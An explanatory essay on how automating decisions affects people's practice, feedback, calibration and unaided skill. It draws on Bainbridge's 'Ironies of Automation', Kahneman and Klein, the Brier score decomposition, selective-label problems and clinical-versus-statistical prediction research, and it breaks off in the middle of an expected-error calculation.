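# How automation affects people's chances to practise judgement and check it against outcomes

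## Calibration, feedback and unaided skill

Automation moves judgements from people to machines. A scoring program decides who gets a loan, an autopilot holds an aircraft on course, and image-reading software marks possible growths while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. People who used to make these judgements alone may make fewer of them and see less of what follows. This could affect both their unaided skill, meaning how well they do the task with the machine switched off, and their calibration, meaning how accurately they judge their own ability. Both matter when people are expected to catch a machine's errors or take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this concern in 1983.

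Researchers use the term "skill decay" for the loss of a skill through lack of use, and "deskilling" when a change in how work is organised or automated causes that loss or keeps newcomers from acquiring the skill.

### How practice trains judgement

People improve their judgement by committing to a prediction, acting on it, seeing the outcome, and revising how they judge the next case. For example, a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit may suspect that a baby is developing an infection. She tells the doctor, who orders a blood test, and the result shows whether she was right. After enough cases, she notices signs that a newcomer misses. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on such nurses, who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. A few of the signs they used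 were the opposite of those that doctors look for in adults.

The cycle can break at any step. Someone who never states a prediction has nothing definite to compare with the outcome, and someone who reads the machine's answer first may never form a prediction. The outcome may never arrive, or may arrive only for some cases. A bank that turns an applicant down does not learn whether that person would have repaid. This is selective feedback, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees.

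Acting on a judgement sometimes causes the outcome that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the infection and made his predictions come true.

People can also fail to revise their judgement when the results are clear. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was confident he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in each new case. Feedback on outcomes therefore does not guarantee learning, though learning seems unlikely to continue for long without it.

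### Accuracy, calibration and fluency

People who worry about losing "judgement" may mean a loss of accuracy, calibration or fluency. Accuracy is how often, or how nearly, a person gets the answer right. Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Fluency is how quickly and easily a person gets from a situation to an action.

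The fireground commanders studied by Klein and colleagues are an example of fluent judgement. Under time pressure, most commanders thought of a single plausible option, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work, rather than comparing two options as the researchers had expected. They could decide this way because ten years or more of real and imagined fires had given them a store of patterns. Chess masters have a similar store, which researchers have estimated at 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

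A person can lose some of one of these abilities and keep the others. A doctor who returns to the wards after two years in management may reach the same diagnoses as before but take twice as long. That delay may not matter much on a ward round, but in a cockpit a correct answer that comes late can be useless. Another doctor may be as quick as ever but a little less accurate. A third may have lost some accuracy without lowering their confidence to match, and so be less well calibrated too. An experiment that measures only speed therefore does not show whether accuracy has changed, and one that counts only right answers does not show whether people knew which of their answers to doubt.

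### Scoring a forecaster

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines calibration by long-run frequencies. For example, 80% of the statements to which a person assigns a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be true. The person is overconfident if only 70% are true and underconfident if 95% are. A single outcome can't show whether someone is well calibrated, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. The research reviewed in the paper found overconfidence in most tasks. Weather forecasters were the notable exception, as *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) also reported.

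Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

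In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Sort the N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. In group k, let pₖ be that probability, nₖ the number of forecasts, and fₖ the share of events that happened. Let b be the share that happened overall, the base rate. Then, adding over the groups:

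- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the events, not on the forecaster.

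Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts. She says 80% fifty times, and 35 of those events happen. She says 20% the other fifty times, and 15 happen. The observed rates are 70% and 30%, so she misses by 0.1 in both groups and her calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Half of the 100 events happen, and each group's rate differs from that base rate by 0.2, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22, and averaging the 100 squared differences between forecast and outcome gives the same figure.

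The table sets her beside three other forecasters who face events with the same base rate.

| What the forecaster says | What happens | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 70% and 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70% or 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% or 40% | 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, though he knows only the base rate and nothing about any particular case. Bröcker makes the general point in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that well-calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. The forecaster in the last row is badly underconfident but still has the best score of the four, because she can tell the cases apart.

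The two faults also need different repairs. The first forecaster could turn into the second by saying 70% whenever she feels like saying 80%, and anyone with a record of her past forecasts could make this correction for her. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that this kind of correction will not supply resolution. If automation harms only people's calibration, a scorecard might restore it fairly easily, but people who stop noticing what distinguishes one case from another have to learn the cases again.

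Because of the uncertainty term, comparing people's Brier scores before and after automation can mislead. If 10% of an office's files contain an error, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a clerk who puts the chance of error at 10% every time scores 0.09. If a machine then clears the obvious files and half of the remainder contain an error, uncertainty rises to 0.25. The clerk's Brier score will probably get much worse, even though the clerk has lost no skill.

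### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for relying on a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

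Firefighting and medicine meet the first condition fairly well. Stock-picking and long-range political forecasting hardly meet it, and experience in them mostly makes people overconfident. An environment can be regular and still involve chance, as in poker, where good players reliably find the better bets. The second condition can fail even in a perfectly regular environment, as when firefighters face a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is damaged and they had no reason to expect it. It can also hold for one part of a job and fail for another. For example, auditors who are expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

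Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling confident is no guide to being right. An intuition that comes from long experience feels the same as one that comes from a crude mental shortcut. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very confident. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition instead by the environment and the person's history of learning that environment.

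Automation mainly affects the second condition. It does not change how a building burns, but a fire commander who no longer makes the decisions gets less practice at them. If the warning about confidence is right, that commander may not notice any loss of skill. The article reviews how people acquire intuitive skill but does not follow experts who stopped using theirs. It therefore gives good reason to expect that newcomers who never practise and get feedback will not become experts, but much less reason to think that a veteran of twenty years will lose the skill quickly.

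Where the first condition fails, there may be little human skill to lose. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts' judgements and mechanical rules, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The rules did better largely because they were consistent, whereas people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions. Algorithms also do better in highly predictable work, where people fail through lapses of attention. Even so, both psychologists wanted people to supervise the algorithms, though they recognised that operators grow more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias.

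### Advising, proposing and deciding

How much of the training cycle remains depends on how much of the decision is automated. Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a later version that runs from a system that "offers no assistance" to one that acts without human intervention. Three levels are enough to describe the effects on practice and feedback.

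A machine may advise by laying out the options, narrowing them down or recommending one, while the person makes the decision. The person can still practise judgement and check it against outcomes, provided that they form a view before reading the advice.

When a machine's decisions are subject to approval, it acts once a person consents or, in a weaker form of approval on the FAA's scale, unless the person objects within a limited time. The person judges a proposal but no longer has to produce one. Some approvers will work through the case themselves, and others will approve the proposal without doing so. The approval looks the same either way, so delegation, in the sense that matters for skill, means letting a machine make a judgement that a person would otherwise have made, whether or not the person signs it off.

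When a machine decides alone, the person at most watches or reads a report afterwards. Any outcome is feedback on the machine's judgement, and the person learns about their own judgement from it only if they made a private prediction first.

Newer schemes for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, divide the scale differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver and observer correspond closely to the second and third degrees above, while the collaborator divides the task with the agent. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, so the amount of practice left to people is partly the developer's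 choice. Feng and colleagues recommend the lower levels where users want to build or keep a skill, and suggest that an agent could deliberately hand some tasks back. They base this advice on the general value of doing a task oneself, and report no trial of it.

The FAA's chapter instead starts with the failure of the machine. It requires that people be able to resume manual control, and warns designers not to rely on manual skills that the automation may have degraded.

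People disagree about how delegating decisions to machines affects human judgement. Some think it weakens judgement, because people who stop making predictions and seeing outcomes lose the skill and their sense of how far to trust themselves. Others accept that unaided skill may decline but think better decisions can justify the loss. A third group thinks machines can provide more practice than they take away, by giving people more cases to try and quicker, clearer results than ordinary work does.

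## The view that delegation erodes judgement

The case against delegation is older than today's AI. Its best-known early statement, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), concerns process plants, such as refineries and power stations, where a computer keeps temperatures and flows steady while an operator watches. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is usually checking that the computer is working and taking over when it isn't. Both jobs need skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves, which they no longer do.

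### Bainbridge's argument

Experienced operators can move a process from one level to another smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, because physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when to adjust and by how much. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does. If the reading moves the wrong way, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was a bad one. These difficulties tend to come at a bad time, because people usually take over when something has gone wrong.

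She expected knowledge of the process to suffer too. People recall things more easily if they use them often, and she gave the example of a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and never thought about since. She also held that this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Operators who learn by running a plant form ideas about how it might behave and try out strategies based on them. Trainees taught the same facts in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand or remember much.

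The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. If so, a company could automate, see no decline for ten or twenty years, and discover the harm only when the last of the former manual operators retired.

This problem is worse when the automation is reliable. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it, while those who almost never have to intervene get very little. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

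She also didn't think watching was an easy job that unskilled people could do. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer also works faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. She called checking the computer "an impossible task", and it is odd to rely on human judgement for it if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

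Bainbridge also noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has had no such time and could do badly even with perfect skills. A poor takeover is therefore weak evidence of skill decay unless an investigator can rule out this lack of preparation as the cause.

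Her paper contains no new experiment. She reasons from earlier studies of attention, memory and manual control, and is often tentative. Her remark about later generations, for example, begins with "There is some concern that". One study she cites had mixed results. With the autopilot on, pilots reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things.

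### Where delegation breaks the cycle

The argument also applies to any job where people learn by predicting, acting, seeing the result and revising. Suppose, for example, that a program now handles most of the applications that a bank's loan officers used to review.

The most obvious change is that an officer may make no prediction at all. If she had put a borrower's chance of default at 5% and then hears that he has defaulted, she is surprised and may wonder what she missed. Without a figure in mind, she may feel that she would have seen it coming. In a dissertation, Silverstein (2025) found that people who learned in hindsight later gathered evidence more slowly and made less cautious decisions than people who predicted first and then got feedback. This suggests that studying finished cases is not a full substitute for predicting them, though the research was on training rather than automation.

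The officer may instead make a prediction after seeing the program's answer. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) reports three experiments in which people estimated uncertain quantities with the help of an adviser. Some gave their own estimate before seeing the adviser's, and others saw the adviser's first. Those who saw it first gave estimates closer to the adviser's but thought they had reached them independently, so the two estimates seemed to confirm each other. A loan officer who might have put the risk at 40% alone could say 25% after reading the program's 20%. The loan's outcome then tests her 25% estimate, and she never finds out how accurate 40% would have been.

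Sometimes the outcome is recorded, but the people who used to make the decision don't see it. A loan officer who grants a loan herself may have to deal with the borrower if he stops paying. When a program grants the loan, the record of the default may go only to the team that maintains the program. Automation doesn't require this, and a bank could send the results to its loan officers as well.

In other cases, acting on a prediction prevents the outcome that would have tested it. If a program warns that a pump is about to fail and engineers replace it, nobody learns whether the pump would have failed. This was also true when an engineer gave the warning. Bainbridge described a version specific to automatic control. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can "camouflage" it by holding the readings steady until the fault is too large to control. An operator running the plant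 by hand might have noticed the drift much earlier.

Even when the outcome arrives, it may be unclear whose judgement it reflects. An officer who follows the program's advice can take credit when the borrower repays and blame the program when the borrower defaults, or she can attribute both outcomes to the program and learn nothing about her own judgement. Careful records don't fully solve this. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that when an officer decides with AI assistance, nobody can also observe what that officer would have decided without it.

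Finally, the program may settle the routine applications and pass on only the rare, difficult ones. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. The officer also has to judge these cases with instincts she formed on a different mix of applications. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a similar problem with a personnel manager who relies on a test that worked well in the past. The local university lowers its admission standards, highly qualified graduates stop appearing among the applicants, and the manager doesn't know that the pool has changed. In the same way, applications that "felt like" a 10% risk to the officer may have carried that risk when she saw every application, but may carry a different risk among the few that the program could not settle.

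An employer could easily fix some of this, for instance by asking officers to write down a prediction before they see the program's answer. It is much harder to learn an outcome when the decision itself prevents anyone from observing it.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth examined hidden outcomes in a paper about why people stay confident in poor judgement. It opens with La Rochefoucauld's remark that everyone complains of their memory and nobody of their judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth explain this confidence by the way many decisions are set up, without assuming that people are vain.

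Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 60 of them would do it well. A manager hires 20 by a method that is no better than chance. On average, 12 of the 20 do well, so the manager sees a success rate of 60% and may conclude that the method works. Of the 80 rejected applicants, 48 would also have done well, which is again 60%. The manager never sees how they would have done, and without that comparison cannot tell that the method adds nothing.

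If the company also gives new recruits good mentors, and this raises their success rate to 75%, the same manager will see 15 of the 20 do well. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their 1978 argument that the share of applicants selected, the base rate and the effects of being selected can together give people encouraging results whether or not their judgement is any good. Using a formal model of the process, they had found a wide range of conditions under which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way. They add that people tend not to look for evidence against their beliefs, so a manager might not check on the rejected applicants even if it were possible.

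Einhorn and Hogarth's best-known example is a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip better, and he takes this as proof. Like the physician who spread typhoid while diagnosing it, he partly causes what he predicts. He could test his judgement by giving some promising customers poor service and some others good service. But if his judgement is sound, the test will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth thought such conflicts between earning now and learning for later were common, and doubted that people who noticed them would choose to learn.

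Occasionally an accident reveals the hidden outcomes. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* introduces its experiments on unstructured interviews with a case from 1979, when the state legislature in Texas made a medical school in Houston take 50 extra students. The school had first turned these applicants down, largely on impressions from such interviews, but they went on to do as well as the other students. Without the legislature's intervention, the interviewers could have gone on for decades without learning that their impressions added so little.

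Machine-learning researchers face the same gap when they test whether a program would decide better than people. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave it its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a program learns from or is tested against. In their bail example, no one can see whether a defendant fails to return to court unless a judge releases that defendant, so the recorded cases are not a random sample of all defendants.

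D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the loan officers or the program had been right about applicants the officers approved and the program would have refused. There were no such records for applicants the officers refused and the program would have approved, because the company never lent to them.

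Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, officers refuse 150 whom the program would accept, so the company never learns whether those 150 would have repaid. If all of them would have defaulted, the program would have made 150 more mistakes on this group than the officers did. If all of them would have repaid, it would have made 150 fewer. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide, however many loans the company has on file. This agrees with a formula that D'Amour derives from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which the width of the range is proportional to the share of applicants whom people refuse and the program would accept.

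Selective feedback existed long before automation, but delegation can make it worse. A loan officer in 1950 at least saw what happened to the applicants she approved, and she could occasionally approve someone just below her usual standard and see the result.

Officers also differed in how strict they were, so a lenient officer's loans show what happens to borderline applicants whom a strict officer would refuse. Methods for dealing with selective labels use these differences. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare a program with the most lenient decision-makers, and D'Amour explains how a trial of two groups of human decision-makers can narrow the range of possible answers further. If one program with a fixed cut-off replaces all the officers, that variation disappears unless the bank deliberately approves some applicants below the cut-off.

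Another method fills the gaps directly with human judgement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) proposes adding data based on cases on which experts consistently agree, so that a program can learn what the experts already seem to know. This makes sense if the agreement comes from real expertise. It would be less useful in a profession that had already handed over its decisions and whose members had learned mainly from the program.

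### How much evidence delegation removes

When delegation leaves people with fewer cases, it also makes it harder for them to notice that they are badly calibrated. Suppose an insurance assessor gives each of 200 claims in a year a 70% chance of being genuine. If she were well calibrated, about 140 would be genuine, but only 110 (55%) are.

Chance would almost never produce a gap as large as 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far an observed share typically strays from the true rate by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n cases and a true rate p. With p = 0.55 and n = 200, it is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The gap is more than four times as large, so anyone who kept a tally would know that she was overconfident.

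Now suppose that a program takes over 95% of these claims and leaves her with 10.

| | 200 claims | 10 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claims expected at 70% | 140 | 7 |
| Average number at the true rate of 55% | 110 | 5.5 |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 3.5 | 15.7 |
| Gap of 15 points, in standard errors | 4.3 | 0.95 |

She expects seven genuine claims and will typically get five or six. A perfectly calibrated assessor would get six or fewer about 35% of the time, so this result should not worry her much. About 27% of the time she will get seven or more, and her record will look fine. She needs about 44 claims to reach a gap of two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Assessing that many used to take her less than three months. It now takes more than four years, by which time the program and the claims may both have changed.

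Learning to tell cases apart is harder still, because it means dividing the same few cases into groups. Suppose half of the claims share some feature, and 65% of those are genuine, compared with 45% of the rest. With 100 claims in each group, the difference is about three standard errors, and an attentive assessor could discover it. With five in each group, it is about two-thirds of a standard error. Delegation may therefore reduce her chances of improving her resolution more than her chances of correcting her calibration.

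These figures rest on the assumption that the 10 remaining claims resemble the original 200. If the program passes on only the difficult ones, a poor result might reflect harder claims and be weak evidence about her judgement in general. Hogarth and colleagues note that even a larger sample may not help when the cases people learn from differ systematically from the ones they have to judge.

The example also depends on what happens to the other 190 claims. It still emerges whether most of them were genuine. If the assessor wrote down a probability for each claim before the program decided, and the company told her the results, she would have as much evidence about her calibration as before. She loses that evidence because she stops predicting or stops hearing the results, both of which delegation makes likely but not inevitable.

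### Who holds the view now

Bainbridge's paper still has a large following among people who study accidents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Barry Strauch argues that the problems she described remain unresolved. Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. He counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by November 2016, more than three times as many as had cited a well-known 1980 paper on cockpit automation. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people controlling a system by hand noticed its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. That supports her doubts about monitoring, but the people at the controls may have been paying closer attention, so it doesn't show that monitoring eroded a skill.

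Some researchers apply the view to chatbots and other generative AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that the field of AI safety has neglected deskilling. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling. They suggest several reasons, including that such harms are hard to identify early, whereas a violent or hateful answer is immediately visible. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and the count measures researchers' attention rather than how much deskilling takes place.

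The most detailed recent account is *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, which Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and three colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Here it means the ability to make sound decisions in a particular situation, including moral ones, which managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. According to the University of Bath's summary, *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, managers under intense time pressure may use AI as a shortcut, and so stop asking important questions, seeking other perspectives or learning from what happens around them. The researchers call the resulting loss "epistemic de-skilling".

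People can develop judgement by working through a case as well as by checking predictions against outcomes. A manager settling a dispute between two employees may never see a clear outcome, but still gains experience by talking to both of them, hearing conflicting accounts and deciding which details matter. If an AI system supplies the first interpretation, the manager may skip all of this, and even perfect feedback on the final decision would not replace that experience.

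According to the model, AI can strengthen judgement as well as weaken it. Managers who know they will have to justify a decision may use AI to challenge their assumptions and explore alternatives. When the system can't explain its answer well, they have to work out the reasons themselves, which can strengthen their judgement. The researchers call this "epistemic up-skilling". It seems likely to work best for people who already have some judgement, since a manager needs to know a fair amount to notice a gap in a fluent explanation that might satisfy a newcomer.

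In *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, Nordqvist (2026) stresses that the model is theoretical and still needs testing. He also cites a 2025 survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports, and it can't show whether people think less because they trust the AI or trust it more on tasks that need little thought.

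### Lost opportunity and lost skill

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that, although people who delegate may make fewer predictions and see fewer outcomes, their judgement doesn't necessarily get worse.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise imply that the objection is weak when applied to newcomers, who have no skill to fall back on. It is stronger for veterans. An assessor who handled 200 such claims a year for 20 years has seen 4,000, and another 190 might have taught her very little. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect unused skills to fade but did not say how quickly, and if a skill takes 30 years to fade, the loss would hardly matter to someone who retires in 10.

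Supporters of the view often rely on Einhorn and Hogarth's work, but it also raises a further difficulty for them. If hidden outcomes teach people to be confident in poor judgement, some of the experience that delegation takes away was harmful. The manager who hired no better than chance would lose no skill by handing the job to a program, and might avoid another decade of false encouragement. A supporter can reply that the manager's confidence may well persist after the hiring stops, and that a manager who no longer hires anyone has even less chance of discovering the mistake. This reply is plausible, but it only shows that delegation can leave people overconfident, which is different from showing that they lose a skill they once had.

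The view is also difficult to test. If experienced staff do just as well without the machine five years after it arrived, supporters can reasonably answer that these people are still using skills they learned before then, as Bainbridge expected. Studies of experienced staff therefore can't settle whether the view is right. A better test would compare newcomers who trained with the machine to newcomers who trained without it, scoring both groups on the same cases with the machine off.

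## The view that losing an unaided skill can be a fair price

Some people accept much of Bainbridge's argument and still favour delegation. They value a skill for the decisions it leads to, so if a machine decides better, they don't mind much that people can no longer do the job alone. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, but hardly anyone objects to calculators for that reason. In Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults*, the neuroscientist Chiara Scarampi says that handing mental work to tools such as reminders and GPS is "not inherently harmful" and can free people to think about more complex tasks.

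Whether the exchange is fair depends on how good the lost judgement was and how often people will need it again.

### Experts against simple rules

In many fields, the judgement that automation replaces may not have been very good. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the evidence back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

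In later comparisons, the experts had more help. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test and the high-school record. The counsellors also had a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men. Wittman had found a much larger gap in 1941, when comparing hospital psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy with those of a 30-item scale. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%.

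The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that a professional weighs the facts informally, and "statistical" or "mechanical" means that a formula or table does. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but other researchers later corrected an error in it. After that correction, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

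Grove, Zald and colleagues then reviewed 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which Kahneman and Klein cite. Clinicians were clearly more accurate than the rules in only eight studies, where a clear difference meant one about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the rule, and more. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so the reviewers could not identify a field in which clinicians reliably do better.

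Experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the rules. This is perhaps the most useful finding for people who think automation's benefits justify the loss of skill, because if years of practice did not help clinicians catch up with a formula, taking that practice away may do little harm. The finding also fits Einhorn and Hogarth's argument that people can work for a long time without seeing the outcomes that would show them their mistakes.

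Nearly half of the studies, however, found a tie between the rule and human judgement. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the rule because rules usually cost less. Lower cost is a good reason to use a rule, but an organisation that automates after a tie gives up its staff's skill to save money, without improving decisions for the people it serves.

Many of the rules also depended on human observation. Staff had to fill in Wittman's scale from a patient's history and a psychiatric examination, and some items required considerable interpretation. The formula only combined their observations. A hospital that adopts such a scale still needs people who can examine patients, and they practise doing so every day. A program that reads the notes or the scan itself also takes over the observation, and the old comparisons offer little guidance on the effects of that change.

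### What earlier tools did to people's skills

People have worried about tools that do mental work since Plato, who objected to writing. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that hardly anyone now thinks literacy has diminished human thought. They also cite two meta-analyses on calculators in school. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. Both found that calculators generally improved students' mathematical skills, but Hembree and Dessart found an exception in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students.

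Using a calculator during a test naturally raises students' scores, so the relevant results are from tests without one. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), an earlier dissertation covering 53 studies, reported these separately. After lessons with calculators, low-ability students in all grades and average high-school students did better with pencil and paper than students who had not used calculators. Calculators made no difference to the calculation skills of high-ability students, or of average students up to eighth grade. Problem-solving improved in all grades.

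These results test unaided performance about as directly as a supporter of the view could want, but they come from classes that added calculators to traditional teaching, so the students were still learning the methods that the calculator could have replaced. Ellington also found too little data to say whether the skills lasted. The studies therefore show that students can learn arithmetic with a calculator to hand, but not that an adult who stops doing arithmetic will keep the skill.

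There is much more evidence on older adults. In *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, Benge and Scullin (2026) summarise their 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies, which covered 411,430 people aged 50 or over, with an average age of 69 at the start. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet were less likely to have cognitive impairment. Some researchers had feared the opposite, that a lifetime of relying on devices would cause a decline known as "digital dementia".

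Baylor University's press release *Digital Dementia* gives the difference as a 58% lower risk, but UT Austin more accurately describes it as lower odds. If 20% of non-users were impaired, 58% lower odds would mean that about 9.5% of users were, so their risk would be a little over 50% lower. In the studies that followed people over time, for an average of 6.2 years, users' rate of decline into impairment was about 26% lower (95% confidence interval 16% to 34%), according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

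This evidence does not show that devices protect the mind, because people whose memory is starting to fail may give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern. Benge warns that "correlation is not causation". Only 15 of the studies adjusted for socio-economic status and only 22 for health, although the association remained in those studies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of technology can reduce the risk of cognitive impairment* (2025), the psychologist Joana Vanesa Pérez adds that many studies relied on people's own reports of their technology use and did not record when it began.

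The meta-analysis is strong evidence against a general loss of mental ability, but weak evidence about any particular skill. An accountant could lose the ability to spot a suspicious entry and still pass every test for dementia. The people in these studies had learned to read, calculate and make decisions before they owned a computer, so they resemble the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described. Scullin says they mostly used their devices for stimulating activities such as puzzles, reading the news and talking to friends, so probably few of them were delegating professional judgements.

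Not all earlier tools have been harmless. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. Someone who thinks losing an unaided skill can be acceptable can grant this and still ask how often drivers have to find their way without a phone, and how badly it goes when they do.

### An expected-error calculation

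Suppose that people working by hand get 5% of decisions wrong, while a machine gets 2% wrong. After years of relying on the machine, the same people would get 10% wrong without it. These figures are invented, but anyone can substitute their own. If the machine is out of action 1% of the time, the average error rate is:

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.08%

This is less than half the manual rate, even though outages now produce twice as many errors as manual work did. To find when automation stops paying, let m be the manual error rate, a the machine's rate and d the rate of a deskilled person. The break-even share of time spent in outages is:

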